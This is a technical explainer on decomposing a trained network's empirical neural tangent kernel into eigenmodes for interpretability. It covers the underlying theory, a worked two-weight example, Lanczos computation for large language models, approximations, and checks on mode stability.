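# Decomposing a trained network's neural tangent kernel to find the modes that carry what it learned

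## What the kernel of a trained network is and what its modes mean

The neural tangent kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry measures how much a small change in the weights that moves the network's output on one input also moves its output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to study training, and proved that in the limit of infinitely wide networks the table stays fixed during training. More recently, researchers have computed the kernel from the final weights of trained networks, split it into eigenvectors and compared the leading ones with features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network detects, written as a function from inputs to numbers.

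This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a trained network arrives at its outputs. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) proposes that the top eigenvectors of the kernel may track what the network has learned to detect. Lin is partly motivated by dissatisfaction with the usual candidates for features, single neurons and sparse combinations of neurons, which may be neither a complete list nor the only possible one.

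### From gradients to a kernel

For a network with p weights and, for simplicity, a single output, the gradient on an input is the list of p derivatives of the output, one for each weight. Each derivative measures how fast the output on that input changes as that weight changes. The gradients for N chosen inputs, stacked as rows, form the Jacobian J, a matrix with N rows and p columns.

The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, is

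K = J J^T.

The kernel is an N × N matrix whose entry K_ij is the dot product of the gradients for inputs i and j. A large positive entry means that a weight change that raises the output on input i tends to raise it on input j too. If the entry is zero, a gradient step on one input does not change the output on the other, to first order. When each input has several outputs, the Jacobian J has more rows, and the larger kernel can be reduced to an N × N matrix in several ways.

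An empirical kernel is computed from the actual weights of a finite network, unlike the theoretical kernel of an infinitely wide one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it depends on the chosen inputs, the current weights and the network's parameterisation, so two networks that compute the same function can have different kernels.

Gradients are related to features through the chain rule. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight that joins two units is the activation of the sending unit times the sensitivity of the output to the receiving unit. Two inputs therefore have overlapping gradients when they activate the same units and the output depends on those units in the same way. The link is easiest to see in the last layer. Lin writes out the kernel for the output weights of a small two-layer network, and for any one output this kernel is the matrix of inner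 products between the inputs' hidden-layer activations.

### What one small step of training does

Let y be the list of target outputs and g the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each output. Gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

Δw = −η J^T g.

To first order, a weight change Δw alters the outputs by J Δw. Putting the two together,

Δf ≈ −η J J^T g = −η K g.

So the kernel converts errors on the data into changes in the outputs, and the error on input j affects the output on input i in proportion to K_ij. This derivation applies to networks of any width, as long as the step is small enough for the first-order approximation to hold.

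For the squared loss, half the sum of (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the inputs, g is the error r = f − y, and one step turns r into (I − ηK) r. Because K is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, it has N perpendicular unit eigenvectors u_1, u_2, … with eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. A mode is one of these eigenvectors together with its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every data point, so a mode is a pattern over the data. The eigenvector's overall sign is arbitrary.

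Write the error as a mixture of modes, with c_i = u_i · r as the amount of mode i. One step multiplies c_i by (1 − ηλ_i). If K stays constant, then after t small steps

c_i(t) ≈ e^(−ηλ_i t) c_i(0).

The error along each mode decays independently at a rate set by the mode's eigenvalue. It decays faster along modes with larger eigenvalues and never decays along a mode with eigenvalue zero. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the usual name for this ordering, spectral bias.

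Jacot and colleagues tested this on 512 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer, the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. They then trained networks of three widths towards a target that differed from the starting output only along the second mode. In theory, the error should shrink along a straight line at a rate set by the second eigenvalue. Wider networks kept closer to that line. To the researchers' surprise, narrower networks seemed to converge faster, which they thought might be because the kernel grew during training.

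The first eigenvalue is about 42 times the second, but its mode is nearly constant over the digits, so adding it raises every output by about the same amount. A large eigenvalue means that small weight changes easily produce the mode's pattern, even though that pattern need not be an interesting property of the input.

### The lazy regime, and leaving it

The decay law assumed a constant kernel. Training in which the weights move so little that this is nearly true is the lazy regime. There one can replace the network by its linearised version, the first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around the starting point w_0:

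f_lin(x) = f(x; w_0) + ∇f(x; w_0) · (w − w_0).

The linearised network is "centred" when one drops the first term, the network's own output at w_0. It is still a nonlinear function of x, but a linear one of the weights, so its training has an exact solution. For squared loss, Jacot and colleagues derived the function that training converges to when K is invertible:

f(x) = K(x, X) K^(−1) y + [f_0(x) − K(x, X) K^(−1) f_0(X)].

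X stands for the N training inputs, K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between a new input x and each of them, and f_0 is the network's output before training. The first term is kernel regression, a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, with weights that fit the training data exactly. The term in brackets is what remains of the random output f_0. It is zero on the training inputs, and zero everywhere if the network's output is zero before training. The kernel predictor is the function that kernel regression with the eNTK produces, used as a stand-in for the network.

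Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images and measured how much the kernel changed during training. The relative change shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model, whatever its width, becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Laziness depends on whether the loss can fall a long way before the gradients change noticeably.

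Chizat and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt that good networks work this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap is an optimisation problem, since the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly. They attribute this to a badly conditioned linear system, and cite a linearised network with an architecture designed to avoid the problem, which reached 77.4%. The ordinary networks still did much better, which suggests that they gain something by moving their weights and building new features.

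When they do that, the kernel changes too. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe an actively changing kernel as the typical case and link the change to feature learning. The constant-kernel theorem therefore fails for the networks of most interest to interpretability, and replacing the initial kernel in the formula with the final one does not repair the proof. The end-of-training kernel describes exactly how the outputs would respond to one more tiny training step, but it may not describe the function that thousands of earlier steps built. Lin acknowledges this, noting that none of the models in the paper are in the lazy regime and calling the hypothesis a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture". The eNTK below is the kernel at the end of training unless another time is named.

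### Patterns over data, directions in weight space

Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, and for the Jacobian it reads

J = U S V^T.

The columns of U are the modes' eigenvectors u_i, each with N entries. The columns of V are directions v_i in weight space, each with p entries. S is diagonal and holds the singular values s_i. Multiplying out J J^T gives U S² U^T, so the eigenvalues of the kernel are the squared singular values, λ_i = s_i².

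Let v_i be the parameter direction of mode i. To first order, moving the weights a small distance ε along v_i changes the outputs only in the mode's pattern, by ε s_i u_i. Modes are therefore more than a statistical summary of the data. Each mode with a non-zero eigenvalue corresponds to a specific change to the weights, which an experimenter can make to observe its effect.

The same Jacobian also yields a p-by-p matrix, J^T J, which compares weights instead of inputs. If K u = λu with λ above zero, multiplying both sides by J^T gives J^T J (J^T u) = λ (J^T u). So the two matrices share their non-zero eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors of J^T J are the parameter directions.

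J^T J has a life of its own in optimisation, as the Gauss-Newton matrix. For the squared loss above, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, equals

H = J^T J + Σ_i r_i ∇²f(x_i).

*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the second term depends on the remaining errors and on the curvature of the network. The term shrinks as the network fits its data, and Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) note in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* that the approximation therefore improves as the loss falls. (They average the loss over n data points, which divides both matrices by n but doesn't change the eigenvectors.) When the squared error is exactly zero, the Hessian and the kernel have the same non-zero eigenvalues; otherwise their spectra differ, according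 to *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022). For other losses, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers and language models minimise, the Gauss-Newton matrix has an extra factor in the middle, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) gives that general form.

For a well-fitted network under squared loss, the leading modes therefore correspond to the directions in which the loss surface curves most steeply. Influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour back to training examples, use the inverse of the Hessian. Lin points out that inverting it suppresses the leading directions, so the two methods measure different things.

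One gap remains between a mode and a feature. An eigenvector has entries only for the N inputs in the dataset, whereas a feature should have a value on any input. Lin closes the gap by scoring a new input x as

F_i(x) = Σ_j u_i(x_j) K(x_j, x),

which sums the mode's entries, each weighted by the kernel's similarity between x and that data point. On a point of the dataset the score is λ_i times the mode's own entry, so dividing by λ_i recovers the original numbers. The same quantity has a simpler reading in weight space. F_i(x) equals s_i times the dot product of the gradient at x with v_i, so it measures how strongly the output on x reacts when one pushes the weights along the mode's parameter direction.

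### An example by hand

A simple example is a network with one hidden unit and two weights. The unit adds a bias a to the input and squares the sum, and an output weight b multiplies the result, so f(x) = b(x + a)². If training ends at a = 0 and b = 1/2, the network computes x²/2. At these weights, the derivative with respect to a is 2b(x + a) = x, and the derivative with respect to b is (x + a)² = x². For the inputs −1, 1 and 2, the gradients, the kernel and its modes are as follows.

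| Input | Gradient | K with −1 | K with 1 | K with 2 | Mode 1 (λ = 22) | Mode 2 (λ = 2) | Mode 3 (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.30 |

The eigenvalues are easiest to compute from the smaller matrix J^T J, whose rows are (6, 8) and (8, 18). Its trace is 24 and its determinant is 44, so its eigenvalues are 22 and 2. The three-by-three kernel has the same two eigenvalues and a third that is zero.

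The kernel entry between the inputs −1 and 1 is zero, so a gradient step on one has no first-order effect on the network's output at the other, even though both outputs are 1/2. Two inputs are similar under the kernel when their outputs respond similarly to changes in the weights, which equal outputs do not imply.

The first mode has the same sign on all three inputs and is by far the largest on input 2. Its parameter direction is (1, 2)/√5, which means raising both weights, the output weight twice as much as the bias. The second mode raises the output on 1, lowers it on −1 and leaves the output on 2 unchanged. Its parameter direction is (2, −1)/√5, which is mostly a shift of the bias. The third mode is the pattern that no small weight change can produce, because two weights cannot move three outputs independently. If further training had to correct equal errors along the first two modes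 with the kernel held constant, the second error would still be at 91% of its initial size when the first had fallen to 37%.

When mode 2 is extended to other inputs and divided by λ, its value at any x is (2x − x²)/√10, a parabola that peaks at x = 1. Its value at x = 3 is −0.95, the same as at x = −1, so it would be a mistake to label it a detector of negative inputs. Three data points were too few to distinguish a sign detector from a bump centred on 1. A larger dataset makes this kind of mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

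The example also shows how much the Hessian can differ from the Gauss-Newton matrix. With zero error, both have eigenvalues 22 and 2. If the target for the input 2 changes from 2 to 3 and the weights stay the same, the Hessian's eigenvalues become about 19.1 and 3.9. The kernel does not change, because it does not depend on the targets.

### Why leading modes might carry the function

So far nothing connects the leading modes to what the network computes. The connection runs through the kernel predictor. Written in modes, as in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the first term of the regression formula becomes

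f̂(x) = Σ_i (u_i · y) F_i(x) / λ_i,

with the sum over modes whose eigenvalue is above zero. Each term is one mode, extended to the input x, times the amount of the target that lies along it. Suppose that this predictor nearly matches the trained network, and that a few eigenvalues dominate the kernel, so that a truncated kernel built from those few modes is nearly the full one. Then a short list of functions may nearly reproduce the network, and it becomes reasonable to look for its features among them. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the same move in terms that come from physics: rank the modes by eigenvalue, cut the list off at some scale and treat what is left as a coarse-grained description.

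Either assumption can be false, but both can be tested. To test the first, one can compare the kernel predictor with the network on held-out inputs. The CIFAR-10 figures above are not enough to judge the first assumption, because they are for linearisation at the start of training, and a kernel taken from the final weights may do better.

The second needs more than a steep spectrum. On the dataset, F_i(x_j)/λ_i equals u_i(x_j), so the eigenvalue cancels and mode i contributes (u_i · y) u_i. If the regression fits its data completely, a mode with a tiny eigenvalue contributes as much as the first one whenever the target has an equally large component along it. Eigenvalues matter again when training stops early, because the slow modes are then still unfitted, or when data are scarce. The truncation argument therefore also needs the target to lie mostly along the leading modes. Jiang and colleagues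 provide some support for this. They observed across several architectures that larger learning rates bring the leading eigenvectors of the final kernel into closer alignment with the training target. But the number of modes to keep is not obvious in advance. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), which studies neural network fits of functions from particle physics, projected a known function onto the first few eigenvectors of the kernel. As the network approached lazy training, four or five were too few, and the reconstruction error kept growing as training went on.

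In the two-weight network, an approximation with a small error loses the network's most obvious feature, that it ignores the sign of its input. The full kernel predictor is exact, because x²/2 is half of the second column of J (the regression uses a pseudo-inverse, as K has a zero eigenvalue). The top mode holds 22/24 of the eigenvalue sum, about 92%. Keeping only that mode changes the outputs on −1, 1 and 2 from 0.5, 0.5 and 2 to 0.2, 0.6 and 2. This captures 98% of the network's output by squared size, but the truncated function is 0.2x + 0.4x², which no longer treats x and −x alike. Recovering that symmetry requires the mode with the smaller nonzero eigenvalue.

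## Computing the kernel and its leading modes

To compute the modes of a trained network, a researcher chooses a dataset, decides how to combine the network's outputs, and finds the top eigenvectors of the resulting kernel matrix. The dataset and the way the outputs are combined partly determine which modes have the largest eigenvalues. Finding the eigenvectors is routine for a toy network but takes some care for a language model, whose Jacobian is too large to store.

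### Choosing the data

With a single output, the kernel on N points has at most N modes, and they describe the network only on those points. Researchers often use small samples. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues used 500 training images divided equally among the classes, or five per class for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For the language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin used 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each and took gradients only of the prediction for the next token.

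The leading modes depend on the composition of the sample as well as its size. Suppose that m inputs share the same gradient, of squared length k, and that it is perpendicular to the gradients of all other inputs. Those m inputs form one mode, constant on the group and zero elsewhere, with eigenvalue mk. Doubling the number of such inputs doubles the eigenvalue, even though the network is unchanged. So a pattern can rank high because the network's output along it is very sensitive to parameter changes, or simply because many examples share it.

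Lin's sample contains 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech. In every passage, both the true next word and the model's prediction have the intended part of speech. This gives uncommon parts of speech the same weight as common ones, which is sensible for finding grammatical features, but a random sample of the same text would probably put the modes in a different order.

A single data point can determine whether the kernel has a dominant mode. In the two-weight network above, dropping the input 2 leaves a kernel with 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. The eigenvalues change from 22 and 2 to 2 and 2, so neither mode dominates.

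Larger samples can also change what researchers conclude. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, used all of CIFAR-10 and found that in some networks the kernel kept changing until epoch 150 of training. Fort and colleagues (2020), using 500 images, had found that it settled early. The two studies used different versions of the kernel, so sample size may not be the whole explanation. Recomputing the modes on a second sample is an easy precaution. Parameter directions are easier to compare across samples than eigenvectors, because they have one entry per weight regardless of the inputs. Eigenvalues grow roughly in proportion to N, so one should divide them by N before comparing them.

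### Reducing many outputs to one matrix

On N inputs, a network with C outputs has a Jacobian with NC rows, and its full kernel has shape N × N × C × C. The entry K_cd(x, x′) measures how much a weight change that raises output d on x′ also raises output c on x. An eigendecomposition needs a square matrix, and there are three common ways to get one from this kernel.

The per-class kernel keeps a single output c and uses the N × N matrix K_cc. Each mode assigns one number to each input and has a corresponding direction in parameter space. This kernel leaves out the other outputs, which matters little when the outputs play interchangeable roles, as the possible answers in modular addition do. In a language model, it would show only what changes the score of one chosen token.

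The trace kernel averages the per-class kernels. Loo and colleagues use it for most of their statistics:

K_trace = (1/C) Σ_c K_cc.

Averaging the class kernels can hide patterns that matter to only one class. Loo and colleagues measure how much the kernels differ with a specialisation score, which compares each kernel's alignment with its own class's labels to the average alignment of all the class kernels with those labels. The score lies between 0 and C, and it equals 1 if all the class kernels are identical. They computed it only for CIFAR-10, because 100 separate kernels for CIFAR-100 would have required too much computation.

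Another drawback of the trace kernel is that its modes have no single parameter direction along which to intervene. The kernel is the Gram matrix of a wider Jacobian, formed by placing the C per-class Jacobians side by side, so each mode's right singular vector has pC entries instead of p. Those entries specify a separate weight change for each output, but the network has only one set of weights.

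In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024) also divide each entry of the trace kernel by the gradient norms of its two inputs. Every input then has similarity 1 with itself, and a few inputs with huge gradients can no longer dominate. However, the eigenvalues no longer measure how strongly the outputs respond.

The flattened kernel stacks all the outputs into one matrix with NC rows and NC columns. Flattening loses no information, but each eigenvector has an entry for every pair of input and output, while a feature needs one number per input. Lin arranges each eigenvector as a table with one row per input and takes the table's singular value decomposition. The leading left singular vector, multiplied by its singular value, gives each input's score. In Gemma-3-270M, most of each eigenvector lay along this leading component, so one score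 per input was a fair summary. If an eigenvector were spread over several components, a single score per input would miss much of it.

*The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) applies similar averaging to a kernel for a network's hidden states. Averaging over hidden units leaves a matrix over inputs and time steps, and averaging over inputs and time steps leaves a matrix over units. The paper proves that a first-order correction to the hidden states, written as a table of time steps by units, cannot have a higher rank than either matrix. Both ranks are therefore worth checking before concluding that a network responds in many independent ways.

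All the kernels so far differentiate the logits, the raw output scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Differentiating the loss instead gives one gradient per example and so an N × N matrix, with entries g(x)^T K(x, x′) g(x′), where g(x) lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For the cross-entropy loss, g(x) is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. It is almost zero on an example that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so that example's kernel entries are also close to zero. A loss kernel therefore contains much more information about the network's remaining errors than about what it already does well. It also needs labels, which is why Engel and colleagues avoid loss-based kernels.

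Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but such shifts still contribute to a kernel computed from the logits. Subtracting the average logit from each output before differentiating removes their contribution.

### What it costs

For N = 1,000 inputs, p = 100 million weights and C = 100 outputs, the Jacobian has

1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100 = 10^13

entries. At four bytes each, that is 4 × 10^13 bytes, or 40,000 GB, the figure that Lin gives. The other objects are much smaller.

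| Object | Numbers to store | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian | 10^13 | 40,000 GB |
| Flattened kernel | 10^10 | 40 GB |
| Per-class or trace kernel | 10^6 | 4 MB |
| One weight-space vector | 10^8 | 0.4 GB |
| 50 vectors over all input-output pairs | 5 × 10^6 | 20 MB |

The Jacobian is the obstacle. One can compute the kernel a block at a time and discard each batch of gradients after use, but this still takes a lot of computation. Engel and colleagues give the time for the full kernel as NC forward passes plus a term proportional to N²C²p. For the trace kernel, the second term falls to N²Cp. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* offers two exact algorithms that can be orders of magnitude faster than the standard method, but Mohamadi and colleagues point out that they do not reduce the size of the kernel.

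With more data, the kernel itself also becomes hard to store. Mohamadi and colleagues estimate that the full kernel for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images and ten classes, takes over 1.8 terabytes in double precision.

### Finding the top modes without the matrix

An analysis of features usually needs a few dozen modes, and Lanczos iteration can find them without storing J or K. It requires only a way to multiply K by a vector v, and since K = J J^T,

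Kv = J(J^T v).

Automatic differentiation computes the kernel-vector product JJ^T v in two stages. Backpropagation first computes z = J^T v, the gradient of the sum of all outputs weighted by the entries of v. This vector has one entry per weight. Forward-mode differentiation then computes Jz, the rate at which each output changes as the weights move in the direction z. For a large dataset, the first stage adds up each batch's contribution to z, and the second computes the entries of Jz batch by batch.

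The algorithm starts from a random unit vector q_1 and repeats four operations. At step j it does the following, with β_0 = 0:

1. Multiply to get w = K q_j.
2. Record the overlap α_j = q_j · w.
3. Subtract the parts of w that lie along the current and previous vectors: w ← w − α_j q_j − β_(j−1) q_(j−1).
4. Record the remaining length β_j = ‖w‖ and set q_(j+1) = w/β_j.

After m steps, the vectors q_1 to q_m are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as q_1, Kq_1, …, K^{m−1}q_1. Each multiplication by K magnifies the components along modes with large eigenvalues, so this small space approximates the leading modes well. The recorded numbers form a small matrix T, with the α values on the diagonal and the β values on either side of it. The largest eigenvalues of T approximate those of K. If s is an eigenvector of T, then y = s_1 q_1 + … + s_m q_m approximates an eigenvector of K.

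Lin takes 2k steps to find k modes, so 25 modes require 50 products with K. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) applies the same procedure to a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix on the weight side. For the network in the table, storing 50 vectors takes 20 GB on the weight side and 20 MB on the data side.

The algorithm can't find a mode if the starting vector has no component along it. Suppose we start with all the weight on the input 2 in the three-input kernel from the worked example, so q_1 = (0, 0, 1). The first product is (2, 6, 20), which gives α_1 = 20, β_1 = √40 and q_2 = (1, 3, 0)/√10. The second step gives α_2 = 2 and a remainder of exactly zero, so the algorithm stops. The eigenvalues of T are 22 and 0. Both are correct, but the mode with eigenvalue 2 is missing. It has a zero entry on the input 2, so the starting vector had no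 component along it, and multiplying by K could not create one. A random starting vector makes this very unlikely.

Exactly equal eigenvalues are a harder problem to avoid. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos iteration from one starting vector finds only one eigenvector for each distinct eigenvalue, even if that eigenvalue is repeated. Each output has its own weights in the output layer, so that layer's flattened kernel consists of C identical blocks along the diagonal, and every eigenvalue appears C times. A second random start, or a block version of the algorithm that multiplies several vectors at once, can recover the missing eigenvectors.

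### Language models with large vocabularies

A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M has 262,144, so with Lin's 1,024 passages a single vector for the flattened kernel has about 268 million entries and takes about 1.1 GB. Fifty Lanczos vectors would take 54 GB. But the logits all come from a much shorter vector, the final hidden state r(x), which has 640 entries. The unembedding matrix U has one row per token and turns this state into logits:

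f(x) = U r(x).

Lin uses this relation to find the modes of the output kernel K_out while working only with vectors of the smaller size. Let K_r be the kernel built from the gradients of r instead of the gradients of f, and let B be a block-diagonal matrix with a copy of U for each of the N inputs. For any weight that comes before the unembedding, the chain rule multiplies the gradient of r by U, so

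K_out = B K_r B^T.

The eigenvectors of K_r alone would not be enough. They treat all directions in the hidden state as equally important, although U stretches some of them into large changes in the logits and almost ignores others. To correct for the stretching, define

S = B^T B and K̃ = S^(1/2) K_r S^(1/2).

S is block-diagonal as well, with N copies of the 640 × 640 matrix U^T U, so only that small matrix needs a square root. Provided that the columns of U are linearly independent, S has an inverse and one can define Π = B S^(−1/2). Then

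Π^T Π = S^(−1/2) B^T B S^(−1/2) = I,

so Π preserves lengths and angles. Also,

Π K̃ Π^T = B K_r B^T = K_out.

Now let q be an eigenvector of K̃ with eigenvalue λ. It follows that

K_out Πq = Π K̃ Π^T Π q = Π K̃ q = λ Πq,

which makes Πq an eigenvector of the output kernel with the same eigenvalue. The two matrices share all their non-zero eigenvalues, and the output kernel only adds zeros. Running Lanczos iteration on K̃ therefore gives the modes of K_out, with vectors of 655,360 entries, about 2.6 MB each. There is no approximation beyond that of Lanczos iteration itself. Because Π preserves lengths and angles, Lin can even calculate the score for each passage from q without ever forming the large eigenvector.

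The derivation leaves out the weights in U. A formula from Mohamadi and colleagues shows that including them would add the last-layer kernel of inner products r(x) · r(x′) to each output's own block. Lin avoids the issue by using layerwise kernels, each computed from the output matrix of one feed-forward block. Subtracting the average row of U from every row before computing S removes uniform shifts of all the logits.

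### Cheaper approximations

The pseudo-NTK of Mohamadi and colleagues adds up all the logits, divides by √C and treats the result as the network's only output. In terms of the full kernel,

K_pseudo(x, x′) = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_d K_cd(x, x′).

The pseudo-NTK needs one gradient per input instead of C, and for CIFAR-10 it shrinks the kernel from 1.8 TB to about 18 GB. Its formula resembles the trace kernel's but adds cross terms between different logits (c ≠ d), which can cancel the other terms. If a network's two logits always change by equal and opposite amounts, their sum stays constant, so the pseudo-NTK is zero everywhere even though the trace kernel is not.

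Mohamadi and colleagues prove that for a randomly initialised ReLU network of width n, the relative error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof does not cover trained networks. They trained four kinds of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the two kernels during training. The kernels seemed to move apart in overall size and in their largest eigenvalue, but their kernel regression predictions on 500 test images grew closer until they almost matched after 50 epochs. They could not explain this, or why the pseudo-NTK's predictions were usually more accurate.

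One possible reason is that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss barely changes the sum of the logits' output weights. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero on every example, so the updates to the rows of the output matrix cancel in the sum. The pseudo-NTK then describes a random readout of features that the earlier layers have learned. It could still be a good basis for predictions, but it is a risky substitute for the NTK when finding modes, because the two kernels diverged at the top of the spectrum and kernels can give matching predictions without having matching eigenvectors.

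Engel and colleagues instead shorten the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix that maps p numbers to 10,240. This approximately preserves inner products, by the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. In the example with 100 million weights, the projected gradients would take about 4 GB instead of 40,000 GB. The projection takes time proportional to NCp × 10,240, while computing the trace kernel directly takes time proportional to N²Cp, so projecting reduces the arithmetic only for datasets with well over 10,240 points. With 1,000 inputs, it would be about ten times slower, and its advantage would be lower memory use.

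*The Global Empirical NTK* suggests a way to estimate the kernel's leading modes without computing gradients. It factors the kernel for hidden states into a Gram matrix of the vectors that enter the weight matrices and an operator that describes how changes spread through the network. The Gram matrix requires only a forward pass, and its leading modes approximate the kernel's when changes spread about equally in all directions. Otherwise, the operator can reshape the spectrum. In a small recurrent network that had to remember a stimulus, three modes accounted for 95% of the Gram matrix's variance at the start of training, and they predicted the leading modes of the full kernel well.

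For much larger runs, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, give up the eigenvectors and compute a single number, the spectral position:

χ_pos = ‖J^T g‖² / (‖g‖² tr K) = Σ_i [(u_i · g)² / ‖g‖²] (λ_i / tr K).

Here g is the list of loss derivatives, and tr K is the sum of the eigenvalues. The value is close to 1 when a single mode dominates the kernel and the loss gradient lies along it, and close to 0 when the gradient lies along weak modes. The left-hand formula requires only gradients and their norms, and it is exact for full-batch gradients. Measuring the value during the training of Llama 2-type models less than doubled the compute and memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the value scaled as theory predicts in models with fixed random features. It can show whether learning has moved beyond the leading modes, but not which patterns those modes contain.

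### Checking the modes

The first check on a Lanczos result is the residual ‖Ky − θy‖, where θ is the approximate eigenvalue and y the approximate eigenvector. In exact arithmetic it equals β_m times the size of the last entry of s, so computing it requires no extra multiplication by K. The residual bounds the distance from θ to the nearest true eigenvalue. If it is not small compared with the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalues, the vector has not converged and the algorithm needs more steps. Rounding errors also make the Lanczos vectors stop being orthogonal, which produces spurious copies of eigenvalues. Subtracting each new vector's components along all the earlier ones prevents this.

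Modes can be missing even when the residuals are small. In the example that started on the input 2, both residuals were zero, but the eigenvalues found added up to 22, while the diagonal of K adds up to 24. The same comparison works for large kernels, because one can estimate the trace without forming the matrix. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) describes Hutchinson's method, which averages ξ^T K ξ over vectors ξ of random signs. For the three-input kernel, the possible values are 40, 32, 16 and 8. Their average is 24, the correct trace, but an estimate from a few samples can be far off. Hutch++ is more accurate when a few eigenvalues dominate, because it handles the leading part of the matrix separately and uses random vectors only to estimate the rest. According to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), the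 error of Hutch++ shrinks exponentially if the singular values do.

A dominant constant mode brings the effective rank close to 1. Loo and colleagues define the effective rank as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, normalized to sum to 1. It ranges from 1, when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, to N, when all are equal. For the worked example it is 1.33. The squared inner product of the dominant mode with the unit vector whose entries are all 1/√N measures how much of that mode is constant. In the worked example this is 0.59, so more than half of the first mode is a uniform shift. The constant pattern can also be mixed into a group of modes. In a transformer with two key frequencies, Lin expected four Fourier features but needed five modes to cover them, apparently because a constant pattern had mixed in. Subtracting the mean from the vector before and after each product with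 K removes the pattern.

Checking whether one layer dominates the others also takes little compute. The kernel of the whole network is the sum of its layerwise kernels, so each layer's share of the trace equals its share of the total squared gradient norm. In the two-weight network, the output weight has 18/24 of the trace and the bias has 6/24. If we write the output weight as ten times a new weight, the function stays the same, but the gradient with respect to the new weight is ten times as large. The new weight's share of the trace is then 1800/1806, or 99.7%, and the top mode becomes almost exactly proportional to x². Lin found this kind of imbalance in the transformer, which lacked the usual layer normalisation. The spectra of its layers differed by orders of magnitude, and the largest dominated the full spectrum, so Lin analysed the layers separately. Alternatively, one could divide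 each layerwise kernel by its trace before adding them, though any such weighting is the researcher's choice.

Near-equal eigenvalues call for more caution, because a perfectly converged calculation can still return arbitrary vectors. If u_1 and u_2 have the same eigenvalue λ, then for any angle φ,

K(cos φ u_1 + sin φ u_2) = λ(cos φ u_1 + sin φ u_2),

so every rotation of the pair is an equally good pair of modes. The two-input kernel with 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere is such a case. Change the off-diagonal entries to 0.001, and the modes become the sum and the difference of the two inputs, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Change the first diagonal entry to 2.001 instead, and the modes become the individual inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). In general, a small change in the kernel rotates a mode by an angle of roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the neighbouring eigenvalue. Only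 the subspace that the near-equal modes span is stable, provided that a clear gap separates it from the rest. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency often form such a pair, and the algorithm may return any two waves a quarter of a period apart.

One can test for this by recomputing the modes with slightly different data and comparing whole subspaces as well as individual vectors. The overlap score of two subspaces is the sum of squared inner products between their orthonormal bases. It does not change when either basis rotates, and its maximum is the smaller of the two dimensions. If single modes change between runs while the overlap score of their group stays near the maximum, only the group is meaningful. Even unrelated subspaces overlap somewhat, with an expected score of ab/N for subspaces of dimensions a and b in N dimensions. With 56 modes, 28 random directions and 841 points, the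 expected score is 1.86, close to the 1.83 and 1.80 that Lin measured for random controls.

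## Checking that the kernel describes the network

Each mode is one term of the kernel predictor. If the predictor differs from the network, interpreting its modes explains a different model. Researchers should therefore compare the two before interpreting any mode.

The hypothesis to test, called the empirical NTK hypothesis, is that kernel regression with the end-of-training kernel approximates the function the network learned, even if training was far from lazy. Lin cites four studies that confirmed it in some situations, including *What Can Linearized Neural Networks Actually Say About Generalization?* (2021) by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, but adds that there is no general understanding of when it holds.

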